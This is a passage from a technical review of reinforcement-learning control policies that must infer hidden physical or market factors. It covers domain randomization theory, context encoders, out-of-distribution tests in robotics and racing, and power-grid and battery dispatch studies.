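The code describes some aspects of the context better than others. For a point mass with possibly reversed controls, returns rose sharply just as the code's information about whether the controls were reversed leveled off. Its information about the mass kept increasing, but returns did not improve further. For a robot arm, the code's information about the arm's length kept increasing along with returns, which is plausible because the length determines how far each joint must turn.

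### Multiplying by the code instead of appending it

The simplest way to use a code is to append it to the policy's input. Benad and colleagues prove that this method is limited when the factor reverses the correct response. For the cart, let z be +1 for normal wiring and −1 for reversed wiring. The ideal push is −z·s, so the network has to multiply two inputs.

A standard ReLU network divides its input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. Within a region, the effect of changing s is the same for every z. In the product z·s, the effect of changing s is z itself, which varies continuously. No finite network of this kind can therefore match the product exactly over a whole range of s and z. If the code generates the weights instead, two features are enough:

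z · ReLU(s) − z · ReLU(−s) = z·s.

The theorem covers codes that vary over a range. If z is always exactly +1 or −1 and s lies between −1 and 1, an appended code works, since |s + z| − 1 equals z·s and a ReLU network can compute it with two units. But if an uncertain encoder outputs z = 0.5 while the cart is on target at s = 0, the product is still 0 and the cart stays put, whereas |s + z| − 1 is −0.5 and the controller pushes the cart off target. A larger network could reduce this error, so the advantage of multiplication is that it is more robust and needs a smaller network. In the non-overlapping environments, an appended code from a similar encoder scored 0.75, compared with 0.80 for generated weights, which took 79 percent longer to train than the plain appended design.

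The training method can also favor unhelpful codes. VariBAD pulls its estimates toward a single bell curve centered on zero. In Benad and colleagues' tests, it worked adequately when mass and friction varied but less well with reversed controls, where a code halfway between normal and reversed describes neither setting.

### When memory is enough in theory

These methods work in some experiments, but how well could any history-based policy do on a real system it has never seen? Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, answer this by treating domain randomization as a latent MDP in which every simulated MDP is equally likely. The policy π has the highest possible average return over these MDPs and may use the full history. Chen and colleagues then bound

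Gap(π) = V*(real) − V^π(real),

the difference between the best return on the real system and the return that π earns there. Rewards are at most 1 per step, so in an episode of H steps the gap is at most H.

All the bounds assume that the real system is one of the simulated MDPs. They also assume a limited *diameter* D, meaning that for any two states in any of the MDPs, some policy can get from the first to the second in at most D steps on average. Any mistake made while testing can therefore be reversed. In the table, M is the number of MDPs, S is the number of states, and O(·) leaves out constant factors.

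| Set of simulated MDPs | Further assumption | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finite | Any two differ by at least δ in some transition | O(D M³ log(MH) log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴) |
| Finite | None | O(D √(M³ H log(MH))) |
| Infinite | Returns change smoothly near the real system | O(D √(d H log(H·N)) / ν + Lε) |

In the last row, ν is the probability that a randomly drawn simulator lies within distance ε of the real system, and L limits how quickly the policy's return changes with that distance. The quantities d and N measure how complicated the set of simulators is.

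The proof for finite sets starts with a simple policy that an engineer might write by hand. If the MDPs are clearly different, this policy visits the states and actions that distinguish them, rules out candidates until one remains, and then acts optimally for that one. If this policy's gap is at most C in each of the M MDPs, the gaps of the domain randomization policy add up to at most MC. The whole total could fall on one MDP, as in the earlier example with 20 scenarios, so the bound for the real system is MC.

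In the first two rows, the gap grows more slowly than the episode, so the average loss per step approaches zero as episodes get longer. A memoryless policy has no such guarantee. In the noise-free version of A and B, always playing safe loses 0.8 per step however long the episode lasts. Chen and colleagues also prove that memory cannot remove the loss entirely. For any history-based policy, some set of M MDPs leaves a gap at least on the order of √(DMH).

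The guarantees are weak for short episodes. With D = 10 and M = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms, the second bound falls below the trivial limit of H only when an episode exceeds 100,000 steps. In the separated case, δ = 0.1 contributes a factor of 10,000. Actual gaps can be far smaller than these bounds. In the noisy example, the best history-based policy averages 1.6 points less over ten steps than a policy that knows the scenario. The theory also assumes that training finds the best history-based policy, but finding it is PSPACE-hard for latent MDPs in general.

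Chen and colleagues construct a case without a limited diameter in which the gap is proportional to H, the worst possible growth. A walking robot that falls during a test and cannot get up violates the limited-diameter assumption. The gap can be just as large for an infinite set without smoothness.

A memoryless policy can fail in the target system even when the randomized range covers that system's true parameters, as the reversed motor shows. The theorem therefore also helps correct a common description of domain randomization. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), for example, states that this coverage is enough for a policy to perform in the target system.

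### When the history says little about the factor

A history-based policy cannot infer a hidden factor that has no effect on the history. In the noisy example, the safe action gives the same reward in both scenarios, so a policy that takes it under uncertainty gets no evidence about which scenario it is in. A prediction loss does not solve this, since it trains the encoder to interpret transitions but does not train the policy to produce informative ones.

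In *Learning What Matters* (2026), one of the comparison methods for exploration made the robots wobble, which revealed less than probing aimed at the unknown physical quantities. *Poke and Strike* (2025) trains a separate exploration policy to uncover properties of objects that the movements of the task do not reveal at all.

The opposite case, in which the current state already reveals the factor, is easy to mistake for an unimportant factor. Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?*, measure how much knowing the context θ would improve the best prediction of the next state from the current state and action. They call this quantity *predictive headroom*:

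I(θ; s′ | s, a).

The comparison covers three simulated environments, with 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. In Wind, a hidden wind pushes the agent across a grid. In Resistance, each action fails with a hidden probability. In Attractor, one of four hidden corners pulls on a moving point. The last column of the table gives the headroom, and the other columns show how much the contexts differ if each remains as likely as it was at the start.

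| Environment | Fixed reference states | States the agent visits | Headroom in the visited states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

Resistance has little headroom because the contexts differ little under these conditions. In Wind and Attractor they differ a lot, but the agent's position or velocity already shows which way it has been pushed. When Smirnov and colleagues gave the agent in Wind a random position and direction every ten steps, the headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. In Attractor, resetting the position alone raised it only from 0.112 to 0.143, while resetting the velocity as well raised it to 0.473.

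A history encoder may therefore help little even if the factor has a large effect, because a memoryless policy can infer the factor from the current state. These measurements cover one-step predictions under random actions. A trained policy visits other states, and better predictions do not always lead to higher returns.

Short episodes can also make inference pointless. With only two steps in the noisy example, the best policy takes the safe action twice and never tests. If the hidden factor outlasts the episode, the solution is to keep the policy's memory between episodes. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes training in trials of several episodes, where the environment resets after each episode but the hidden factor and the policy's memory carry over. A battery controller with one-day episodes could use this approach, since charging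 efficiency barely changes overnight.

### Factors that change during an episode

A policy that assumes the hidden factor is fixed can become too certain. Suppose the noisy example continues until action 1 has succeeded 20 more times than it has failed. The odds of A are then about a trillion to one. If the scenario switches to B, a policy that keeps choosing action 1 needs more than 30 steps on average before the odds are even again.

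The exact solution is to allow for a change of scenario before each update. If the scenario changes with probability 0.1 per step, a belief of b in A becomes 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b) before the next payment arrives. The belief then never exceeds about 0.96, however many successes occur. One failure lowers it from there to 0.63 and a second to 0.28, so the policy changes its action after two bad results. However, it also reacts to bad luck when the scenario has not changed.

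A policy learns such habits from its training data. *Physical AI* recommends redrawing randomized parameters as often as they vary in reality. If friction stays fixed within every simulated episode, training gives the policy no evidence that friction can change.

The encoder's design can also slow its response to changes in the dynamics. Benad and colleagues acknowledge that rapidly shifting dynamics may impair their method. Sixty-four steps after a change, half of the entries in a window of 128 transitions still predate it. Because the encoder receives the entries in random order, it cannot identify which half is recent.

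For abrupt changes, Murillo-González and Liu use *Bayesian online changepoint detection*, which tracks probabilities for how long ago the last change occurred. When recent movements no longer fit the current pattern, the probability of a recent change rises and older data have less influence. The method summarizes the current pattern as a symbol and passes it to the model that plans the robot's movements. It learns the symbols while the robot operates, so it doesn't require a simulator that knows the true terrain. In tests with simulated and real ground vehicles and a simulated quadrotor in changing winds, models given these symbols learned from less data and controlled the machines better than the baselines.

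Feng and colleagues prove that, under gradual drift, four consecutive observations can identify the distribution over the current context. The correct probabilities are therefore recoverable in principle, but they may not single out one context. In the noisy example, three successes and one failure of action 1 in a fixed scenario leave a 6 percent chance that the scenario is B, even if the policy uses the exact probabilities.

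Because Feng and colleagues' estimate of the context lags one step behind, their planner alternates between generating likely states and actions and revising the estimate. The generated observations contain no new evidence about the real system, so the planner still cannot detect a sudden change until it has affected a real transition. The proof's conditions hold more strongly when the context has a larger effect on the dynamics, which is also when identifying the context is most useful.

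### Factors outside the learned range

A belief can only divide probability among the scenarios that the designer included. Suppose the noisy example takes place in a third scenario, in which actions 1 and 2 always give a reward of −1. The policy tries action 1 and fails, so its belief shifts toward B. It then tries action 2 and fails again, which returns the belief to even odds. This repeats until two steps remain, when the policy switches to the safe action. Its total reward is −7.6, compared with 2 for a policy that makes no inferences.

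The belief alone cannot reveal the problem, because it is always a valid probability distribution over A and B. But eight failures in a row are very unlikely under either scenario, so a controller could detect the problem by monitoring how well its best explanation predicts the results. It could then fall back on a cautious policy when the fit is poor. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* takes a related approach, combining a detector for unfamiliar conditions with further adaptation of the policy.

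A learned encoder has the same weakness, but it is harder to notice. The encoder produces a code for any window of transitions, even one from a machine unlike any in training. The policy then acts on that code, although no training episode has tested what the code means for such a machine.

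## Control experiments outside the training range

Outside the training range, a policy's action depends on how its network happens to extrapolate from its training data. Mistakes there also accumulate, because each wrong action changes the state in which the policy chooses its next action.

### How errors grow

Suppose a memoryless policy trained on carts with motor strengths of 1 and 3 has learned the compromise push of −0.4s, where s is the cart's position relative to the target and lies between −1 and 1. With a new motor of strength c, each push multiplies s by 1 − 0.4c. At a strength of 4 this factor is −0.6, so the cart overshoots but still settles on the target. At 5 the factor is −1 and the cart jumps back and forth forever. At 6 it is −1.4, so an error of 0.01 grows to 0.29 in ten pushes and exceeds 1 after fourteen. The cart is then at positions that training never covered, where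 the network may not follow the −0.4s rule.

Giving a policy the strength c can make it perform worse outside the training range. The ideal push per unit of distance is 1 at strength 1 and 1/3 at strength 3. Suppose a context-aware network connects these two values with a straight line. It works well at strength 2. At strength 4 the line reaches zero, so the cart stands still. At strength 6 the network pushes the cart away from the target, and the distance grows fivefold with each push. The memoryless policy, which doesn't receive c, does better at both 4 and 6.

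A motor strength of 4 is an extreme value of a familiar parameter, and pushing less in the usual direction compensates for it. If the motor is reversed, the push has to go in the opposite direction, whatever the motor's strength.

### Two early studies

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) introduced CARL, a library of standard control tasks with adjustable physical constants, in *Contextualize Me*. They trained a policy on a default pendulum and then changed one constant at a time, to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its usual value. The policy still worked with new starting angles and speeds but often failed when gravity or the pendulum's length changed. Training on varied constants only partly helped. In a pole-balancing task, a policy trained on 64 pole lengths completed about 40 percent fewer episodes than policies specialized for each length. Adding the true constants to the input helped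 in some tasks but not others, and policies did not generalize reliably outside the training range with or without them.

In *Dreaming of Many Worlds*, Prasanna, Farid and colleagues (2024) tested Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and trains a policy on imagined episodes. They trained versions of it on 100 pole lengths and scored them on a scale from 0 for random actions to 1 for a specialist. Every version scored 1.0 inside the training range. Outside it, versions that received positions and velocities as numbers scored about 0.99 or more. Versions that received images scored 0.17 when they weren't given the pole length, 0.21 when the length was added to the input, and 0.37 when it was built into the learned model.

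The physics was the same in both cases, so the unfamiliar images must have caused the failure. When the pole was longer than any in training, the model with the length added to its input reconstructed an image of the longest training pole. Context did not always help. On a walking robot with numerical inputs and two varying factors, the version without context scored 0.76 outside the training range, and the version with context built into its model scored 0.68.

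### Racing unfamiliar cars

Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7, described in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*. They ranked the simulator's roughly 500 vehicles by how unusual they are, using features such as mass, width, weight distribution and type of drive. They trained on the most typical 80 percent and held out the other 100 or so, including a racing kart and a pickup truck.

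SPARC is a variant of the teacher-student method Rapid Motor Adaptation that trains the teacher and the history network at the same time instead of one after the other. The history covers the last 50 steps. The history-based policy chooses the actions during training, so it is trained on the states that its own mistakes lead to.

The table shows results on the held-out cars, averaged over three training runs. Each score is the policy's lap time divided by that of the game's built-in driver, so lower is better. A car that never completes a lap counts as 2.0. The percentages show the share of cars that completed a lap.

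| Policy | Input besides the current observation | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation only | None | 1.064 (95%) | 1.175 (82%) | 0.956 (100%) |
| History input | History | 1.083 (93%) | 1.120 (87%) | 0.955 (99%) |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | History | 1.056 (97%) | 1.300 (78%) | 0.967 (100%) |
| SPARC | History | 1.049 (98%) | 1.120 (89%) | 0.963 (100%) |
| Context-aware | True parameters | 1.135 (91%) | 1.118 (90%) | 1.135 (85%) |

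On the training cars, the context-aware policy is the fastest on all three tracks. On the held-out cars, it beats SPARC only on the Nürburgring, and narrowly. For a kart, the context-aware policy receives numbers unlike those of any training car, much like a strength of 6 for the cart. SPARC receives only the car's recent behavior, which may look more familiar than its specifications. To explain a similar result in a separate test, Grooten and colleagues suggest that history can also supply information missing from the current observation. A policy that received both history and the true parameters would help separate the two explanations, but the comparison does not include one.

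On Catalunya, a short track where almost every car finishes, two simpler policies are slightly faster than SPARC: the observation-only policy and the one with plain history input. On Grand Valley, SPARC leads because it finishes with more cars. Without the 2.0 penalties, its average is about 1.03, compared with 1.02 for the observation-only policy, although SPARC's average includes some difficult cars that the other policy failed to finish with.

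A March 2025 update to the game changed the simulated physics, which provided an unplanned test. Without retraining, SPARC finished with 97 percent of the held-out cars on Grand Valley, down from 98 percent. The policy with plain history input fell from 94 to 73 percent. Both receive the same information when racing, so the difference comes from how they learned to use it. The context-aware policy fell only from 93 to 91 percent, even though the parameters it receives describe the car and not the new physics.

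Grooten and colleagues also tested simulated robots in winds over twice the training range. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, SPARC's average return was 10,018, compared with 7,821 for the context-aware policy and 5,725 for the observation-only one. On the one-legged Hopper, the context-aware policy led with 1,710. The policy with plain history input scored 1,367 and SPARC 1,348, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

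### Roads with changing grip

A car's specifications stay the same during a race, but the road's grip can change mid-bend. D'Souza, Karthikeyan and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-MoE*, simulated a race car on a track with patches of different friction. The training patches had friction coefficients of 1.0, 0.5 or 0.3. The test patches were in new places and had coefficients in the ranges 0.8 to 1.0, 0.45 to 0.6, or 0.25 to 0.35. Some tests used a second track with a new layout.

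SAC-MoE is a memoryless policy that contains four small networks, called experts, and a router that determines how to combine them. It receives neither the friction nor the history. Its choice of experts still varied with friction, so the current state apparently gives it some information about the surface.

The specialist policy trained only at a friction of 1.0 drove the fastest laps on high-friction surfaces but crashed in 89 percent of runs. Almost every high-friction test surface had less grip than the one it had trained on, and nothing in its training rewarded a safety margin. A car's maximum speed through a given bend is proportional to the square root of friction, so the limit at 0.8 is 11 percent lower than at 1.0. The low-friction specialist trained at 0.3, in the middle of its test range, and crashed in 19 percent of runs. This was the best result of any policy on low-friction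 surfaces, where SAC-MoE crashed in 81 percent of runs.

Specialists did worst on mixed surfaces. A controller that was always given the current surface and switched to the matching specialist crashed in every run. A car leaving a dry patch at full speed enters the slippery one faster than the low-friction specialist would have driven there, so that specialist takes over in an unfamiliar state.

The table gives crash rates over 200 test runs per policy. The single networks and SAC-MoE trained on tracks with mixed surfaces.

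| Policy | Receives current friction | Track 1, all surfaces | New track, high friction | New track, all surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | No | 73% | 15% | 52% |
| Single network | Yes | 66% | 97% | 99% |
| SAC-MoE | No | 40% | 0% | 40% |

Friction data helped the single network slightly on the training track. On the new track, the network with this data crashed in 90 to 100 percent of runs on every combination of surfaces. D'Souza and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a mechanism for dividing the work among specialized parts, and note that earlier research found similar weaknesses outside the training distribution. But the single network without friction data lacks that mechanism too, and it crashed far less. New friction values cannot be the main cause either, because the tests on Track 1 also used them. The network may have learned responses to particular combinations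 of surface and bend that did not carry over to the new layout. Chance in training may also have produced a poor policy, since the 200 test runs only reduce the role of chance in testing.

The choice of training scenarios mattered at least as much as the network. When training scenarios were drawn uniformly, all three policies in the table crashed in every run on Track 1 with all surfaces. The rates in the table are for policies trained on the scenario with the lowest recent return 95 percent of the time.

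SAC-MoE performs somewhat worse than the other policies in easy conditions. In a second experiment, a walking robot trained on surfaces with friction values of 1.0 and 0.1. At 1.0, SAC-MoE walked 32.5 meters, while the other policies walked between 37 and 40. On a mixture of 0.05 and 0.5, neither of which was used in training, SAC-MoE walked 24.2 meters, compared with 14.4 for the policy that received the friction value as an input. None of these policies had memory, so the experiments do not show whether memory would have helped. A policy with memory could use past observations to identify the current surface, but as D'Souza and colleagues point out, early observations contain little information about later changes.

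### Deciding when not to adapt

A policy that infers hidden factors needs a fallback for histories it cannot interpret. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) builds one into a controller for a four-legged robot. Like other teacher-student methods, GRAM computes a code from recent history, here eight numbers from the last 16 steps. It repeats the computation eight times with different random inputs. Training makes the eight codes agree on familiar histories, but not necessarily on unfamiliar ones.

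Let z̄ be the average of the eight codes and u their total variance. The policy receives

z = α·z̄ + (1 − α)·z_rob, where α = exp(−β·max(u − δ, 0)).

The code z_rob consists of eight zeros and stands for cautious behavior. When the codes agree, α is 1 and the robot adapts as usual, but as they diverge, α approaches 0 and the robot becomes cautious. Queeney and colleagues set δ to the 90th percentile of the variance u under familiar conditions and choose β so that α is 0.01 at the 99th percentile. If these percentiles were 1 and 2, β would be about 4.6, and a variance of 1.15 would give an even blend.

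Training alternates between ordinary stretches and stretches that teach the policy what z_rob means, so a single episode can contain both. In the z_rob stretches, the policy receives z_rob while a second policy, trained to minimize the first one's return, occasionally pushes the robot. The pushes grow until they can change the robot's speed by 1 meter per second.

All training took place on flat, solid ground with at most 3 kg of added weight. The moderate tests added 6 kg, a 5-degree slope, rough ground or a frozen hip joint. The difficult tests added 9 kg, a 10-degree slope, rougher ground or a randomly chosen frozen joint. Returns range from 0 to 1.

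| Method | Training range | Moderate change | Difficult change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM's training without the blend | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Cautious policy alone | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Adaptive policy alone | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |

GRAM keeps most of the adaptive policy's performance inside the training range and matches the cautious policy far outside it. The second row shows that the blend itself contributes little. Mixing ordinary and cautious training within the same episodes matters more, since a single network that trained on the two in separate episodes scored only 0.46 under difficult changes. Switching between separately trained adaptive and cautious policies scored 0.41, so detecting unfamiliar conditions was not enough.

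The differences were larger on a real robot. GRAM completed all 15 trials with a 9 kg load, on a slippery board, and on a ramp leading to foam, while the cautious policy completed 12 and the adaptive policy 2. Many of the adaptive policy's failures happened when conditions changed during a trial, such as at the first step onto the foam. The cautious policy sometimes got stuck because of its wide gait.

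These trials also show that an unfamiliar kind of change is not always difficult for a policy. All three policies completed every trial with a frozen back hip, even though no training robot had a frozen joint. But the adaptive policy failed all five trials with the 9 kg load, which only extended a parameter already varied in training. When Queeney and colleagues widened the simulated training range to include 9 kg, the adaptive policy became the best choice for that load, and the cautious one was needlessly slow to follow commands. If a designer can anticipate a condition, adding it to training can work better than relying on a fallback.

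### Extrapolating from derivatives

Sometimes the designer knows a system's equations but can train under only a few conditions. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar, 2025) uses the equations to predict what would have happened under slightly different conditions. The policy receives the context, so the method addresses a limited training range, not a hidden factor.

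Take a system with one parameter c and no randomness, in which the next state is s′ = f(s, a, c) and the reward is R(s, a, s′, c). The Bellman equation for a fixed policy is

Q(s, a, c) = R(s, a, s′, c) + γ·Q(s′, a′, c),

where Q is the return that follows action a and a′ is the policy's next action. Suppose all the records come from c₀, and the designer wants values for c₀ + Δ. If f changes smoothly with c, the next state moves by approximately f_c·Δ, where f_c is the derivative of f with respect to c. The reward changes for two reasons. It may depend on c directly, which adds R_c·Δ, and it depends on the next state, which has moved, so this adds R_s′·f_c·Δ. Substituting both changes gives the *context-enhanced Bellman equation*:

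Q(s, a, c₀ + Δ) = r + (R_c + R_s′·f_c)·Δ + γ·Q(s′ + f_c·Δ, a′, c₀ + Δ).

Here r and s′ are the recorded reward and next state, and a′ is the policy's action in the corrected next state under c₀ + Δ. So each recorded step can supply training examples for many nearby values of c.

For the cart, f = s + c·a, so f_c = a. Let the reward be −s′². At the training value c₀ = 1, a push of −0.4 moves the cart from 1 to 0.6, for a reward of −0.36. For a motor of strength 1.5, the corrected next position is 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4, which is exactly right. The corrected reward is −0.36 + 0.24 = −0.12, while the true reward is −0.16, an error of 0.04. For a strength of 1.25, the reward error is 0.01, so halving the distance from the training value divides the error by four.

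Chapman and colleagues prove that the error in Q also grows at most with the square of Δ, under conditions that limit how errors accumulate. If a small difference in state or action can change the next state by L times as much, and the policy's action changes by at most K per unit of state, they require roughly

γ·L·(1 + K) < 1.

A state error can grow by at most a factor of L·(1 + K) in one step, and discounting must more than offset that growth, so γL(1 + K) must be below 1. With γ = 0.99 and L = 1, K must be below about 0.01. Even the cart's push of −0.4s violates this condition, although it shrinks errors, because the bound doesn't account for the direction of the correction.

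The method can work where the proof does not apply. Chapman and colleagues compared it with ordinary training at one context and with domain randomization over true nearby contexts. The method and domain randomization both used shifts of size 0.1. In the simplest task, s′ = s + a + c and the reward is s′·c. Training takes place at c = 0, where every reward is zero, so ordinary training has no signal to learn from. The derivative of the reward with respect to c still shows which direction will increase the reward once c changes. The method did about as well as domain randomization and far better than ordinary training.

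In a pendulum task, both methods also beat ordinary training when gravity or the target changed, but ordinary training was best for masses above about 1.6 times the training value. For a running robot trained at a target speed of 2, ordinary training was best at target speeds above 2.6. The experiments with more complex robots changed only the goal, not the physics, so they did not test the correction to the next state.

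The smoothness assumption fails wherever a small change in the parameter switches the system to different behavior. Suppose a block moves by max(0, a − c) when the push is a and the friction is c. In training, friction is 1 and a push of 0.9 doesn't move the block, so the derivative with respect to friction is zero. If friction drops to 0.8, the block moves by 0.1, but the corrected equation still predicts no movement. The same problem occurs when a tire starts to slide or a foot loses contact with the ground. Reversing a motor is a discrete change with no intermediate wiring, so there is no derivative to measure.

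### Which shifts the policies survived

Policies performed best under moderate changes to a familiar parameter. Grooten and colleagues also trained on a single car whose power and mass varied by up to 25 percent, then tested changes of up to 50 percent. SPARC completed a lap in 99.9 percent of settings outside the training range, and even the observation-only policy did so in 98.8 percent. The hardest settings combined a light car with a powerful engine.

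Policies needed more specific preparation for larger changes to the physics. SPARC handled most unusual cars, and a robot trained to be cautious with GRAM crossed foam and slippery boards. Sudden loss of grip at racing speed remained unsolved. On the new track, SAC-MoE crashed in 40 percent of runs with all surfaces and 94 percent of runs with only slippery ones. Image-based policies also failed on unfamiliar pole lengths that policies with numerical inputs handled easily.

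None of these experiments required a policy to reverse its usual response without practicing the reversal in training. Their successes therefore give no reason to expect a controller trained only on normally wired motors to cope with a motor wired in reverse.

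## Evidence from power, storage and building energy dispatch

Dispatch means deciding, every few minutes or every hour, how much each power plant and battery should produce or absorb. The controller cannot fully observe several conditions that affect this decision. The true load on the network can differ from the forecast, and batteries lose capacity and efficiency as they age. A line may be out of service, prices may barely move for a period, and a building's occupants may change their habits.

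Controllers can observe much of the scenario through meters and forecasts. Grid operators receive the status of their lines, battery controllers measure charge and temperature, and day-ahead markets publish the next day's prices. A controller can largely anticipate a cloudy afternoon, for example, only if it has a solar forecast.

Hidden factors in dispatch also tend to be easier to infer than those in robotics. A small battery affects neither the market price nor the weather, so its controller can learn about both by observing them, whatever actions it takes. In the noisy example with scenarios A and B, by contrast, a policy that acted cautiously learned nothing. Equipment is an exception, because an operator can learn a battery's efficiency only by charging and discharging it.

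### A contextual model of power dispatch

*Stochastic Dynamic Power Dispatch with High Generalization and Few-Shot Adaption* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) applies the argument against a single MDP to power grids. In earlier work, the same researchers used *net load*, which is demand minus renewable output, to judge whether two situations were similar. But two hours with the same net load can need different dispatch. For example, net load might be 500 MW in both. In the first hour, most of the demand is close to a cheap power plant. In the second, the line between that plant and most of the demand is fully loaded, so an expensive local plant has to run.

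Better inputs solve this part of the problem. Deng and colleagues describe the grid as a graph that contains the load, renewable output and stored energy at each connection point, along with the lines between the points. This gives the policy information about location and topology, but not about the kind of day, meaning the pattern that load and renewable output will follow until midnight.

In their contextual MDP, the context C can also change which actions are available. They define C as the record of a whole day:

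C = (c₁, c₂, …, c_T), where cₜ = (sₜ, aₜ, rₜ, sₜ₊₁).

This definition is unusual because the record includes the controller's own actions and is complete only at the end of the day, whereas in Hallak and colleagues' model the context exists before the first action. The record is closer to a history from which a controller could infer the context.

The Meta-GRL method uses an encoder called a meta-learner to compress this record into a code z for the policy. The policy learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that also rewards varied behavior. On a new kind of day, the policy keeps its weights frozen and runs first with a neutral code, then with randomly drawn ones. The meta-learner uses the results to revise z.

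That procedure needs data from a complete day, so Deng and colleagues add a network called a discriminator. They cut complete daily records into initial segments of increasing length and train the discriminator to predict z, the code for the whole day, from each segment alone. In operation, it can revise z at every step.

The main test uses a modified version of a standard network with 39 connection points, and requires 96 decisions a day. Scenarios S1 to S4 have different patterns of load and renewable output, and lines may fail before the day begins. Meta-GRL trained on S1 to S4, with S5 held out. One baseline is *model predictive control* (MPC), which plans ahead using a forecast, carries out the first step, and then plans again. The table gives costs in millions of dollars per day.

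| Controller | S1 | S2 | S3 | S4 | S5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect foresight | 4.53 | 6.72 | 5.07 | 6.05 | 6.36 |
| MPC, looking 6 hours ahead | 4.85 | 6.78 | 5.35 | 6.41 | 6.64 |
| Meta-GRL | 4.87 | 7.18 | 5.52 | 6.49 | 7.20 |
| SAC trained on the tested scenario | 5.80 | 8.47 | 6.21 | 7.62 | 8.06 |
| SAC trained on S1 | 5.80 | 9.77 | 6.74 | 9.18 | 8.57 |
| SAC trained on S1 to S4 | 8.58 | 9.29 | 8.93 | 9.12 | 8.21 |

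On the four training scenarios, SAC incurs 10 to 48 percent higher costs when trained on the mixture than when trained only on the tested scenario. Deng and colleagues say this is because methods based on an ordinary MDP cannot reflect the latent factors.

The paper's results show that this cannot be the whole explanation. Averaged over S1 to S4, the mixed policy's daily cost is 8.98 million, while that of the policy trained only on S1 is 7.88 million. The policies trained only on S2, S3 or S4 also have lower averages than the mixed one, and so does the policy trained only on S5. If all of them have the same inputs and network, mixed training could have produced any of these policies and achieved a lower cost. At least 1.10 million of the mixed policy's daily cost, or 37 percent of its gap to Meta-GRL, is therefore due to a training failure.

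Specialists also perform worse than Meta-GRL, costing 13 to 19 percent more on the four training scenarios, even though they do not have to infer which scenario they are in. Meta-GRL must therefore have advantages besides inferring the scenario, perhaps its graph network or its training procedure. The experiment did not test Meta-GRL without the code z, so it does not show how much the context contributes.

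Results on the new scenario, S5, add little evidence against mixed training. The mixed policy costs only 1.8 percent more there than SAC trained on S5. Meta-GRL costs 12 percent less than the mixed policy, but it was first trained on S5 for a few rounds.

MPC has lower costs than Meta-GRL in all five scenarios. Deng and colleagues give MPC the expected values of load and renewable output as its forecast, which presumably indicates the kind of day ahead. With such a forecast, a controller has much less need to infer the context from history. Real forecasts may be less accurate, and MPC has to solve an optimization problem at every step.

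### What the true load is worth

Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, come closer to isolating the effect of a hidden quantity. They run the same controller on the same simulated days and change only whether it receives a load forecast, an improved estimate or the true values.

The simulated network has 36 substations, 59 lines and one large storage unit. Every five minutes, the controller sets the output of ten generators and may reconnect a line that has tripped. Storage automatically absorbs any surplus or covers any deficit. A run ends if the storage reaches its limit, the network splits or supply can't match demand. Otherwise it lasts 3,000 steps, a little over ten days.

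The improved estimate comes from a filter that approximates a belief about the load. The filter keeps 50 guesses, shifts them as the forecast changes, corrects them with noisy measurements, and passes their average to the controller. In the main test, the filter reduced the typical error at a substation from 5.2 to 3.9 MW.

Hu and colleagues trained five policies with PPO, always giving them the true load, and then froze the weights. They tested each policy on five load patterns like those in training. In a separate stress test with ten patterns, they made the load's swings around its usual level 40 percent larger.

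| Load information | Return, normal swings | Return, larger swings | Runs completed, larger swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 2,769 | 2,473 | 90% |
| Filtered estimate | 2,859 | 2,751 | 96% |
| True load | 2,913 | 2,809 | 98% |

Under normal swings, replacing the forecast with the true load adds 144 points, or about 5 percent, and every run lasts the full ten days. The filter removes only a quarter of the error but recovers 63 percent of those points. Under larger swings, using the true load adds 336 points, and the filter recovers 83 percent of them.

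The stress test also separates the effect of poor information from the effect of leaving the training range. When the swings grow, the policies lose 263 points with the forecast and about 150 with the true load on the patterns that both tests share, so hidden load does not cause more than half of the loss.

The 144 points only approximate the value of knowing the load, because the policies had always received correct figures and so treated the forecast as exact. A policy trained on forecasts might have learned to allow for their errors. If the frozen policies use the true load nearly as well as possible, 144 points is an upper limit on the value of knowing it under normal swings.

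The controller's remaining inputs also nearly determine the total load. They include the output of the generators and renewable plants and the power flowing in or out of storage. Storage covers the difference between supply and demand, so adding these figures gives approximately the total load at the previous step. A policy trained on forecasts could learn to do this sum, but these policies were given the load during training and so did not need to learn it.

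Hu and colleagues also tested simple rules in the same simulator. A rule that matches generation to the load it is given, without managing storage, scored an average of 350 with the forecast load and 839 with the true load. Adding an instruction to steer the storage back toward half full raised the true-load average to 2,952. Perfect load information therefore added about 490 points to the simple rule's score, while the storage instruction added more than 2,100.

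### A market with little to trade

A battery that buys electricity at low prices and sells it at high prices depends on the spread between the two. In *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking and Projection*, Chen, Kuo and Ou (2026) trained a PPO controller for a 10 MWh battery on New York prices from 2018 and 2019, then tested it on two periods in 2020. The first covered February and most of March, and the second ran from April to early June, during the pandemic. In the second period, the average spread within 24 hours was 27.8 percent of its level in training.

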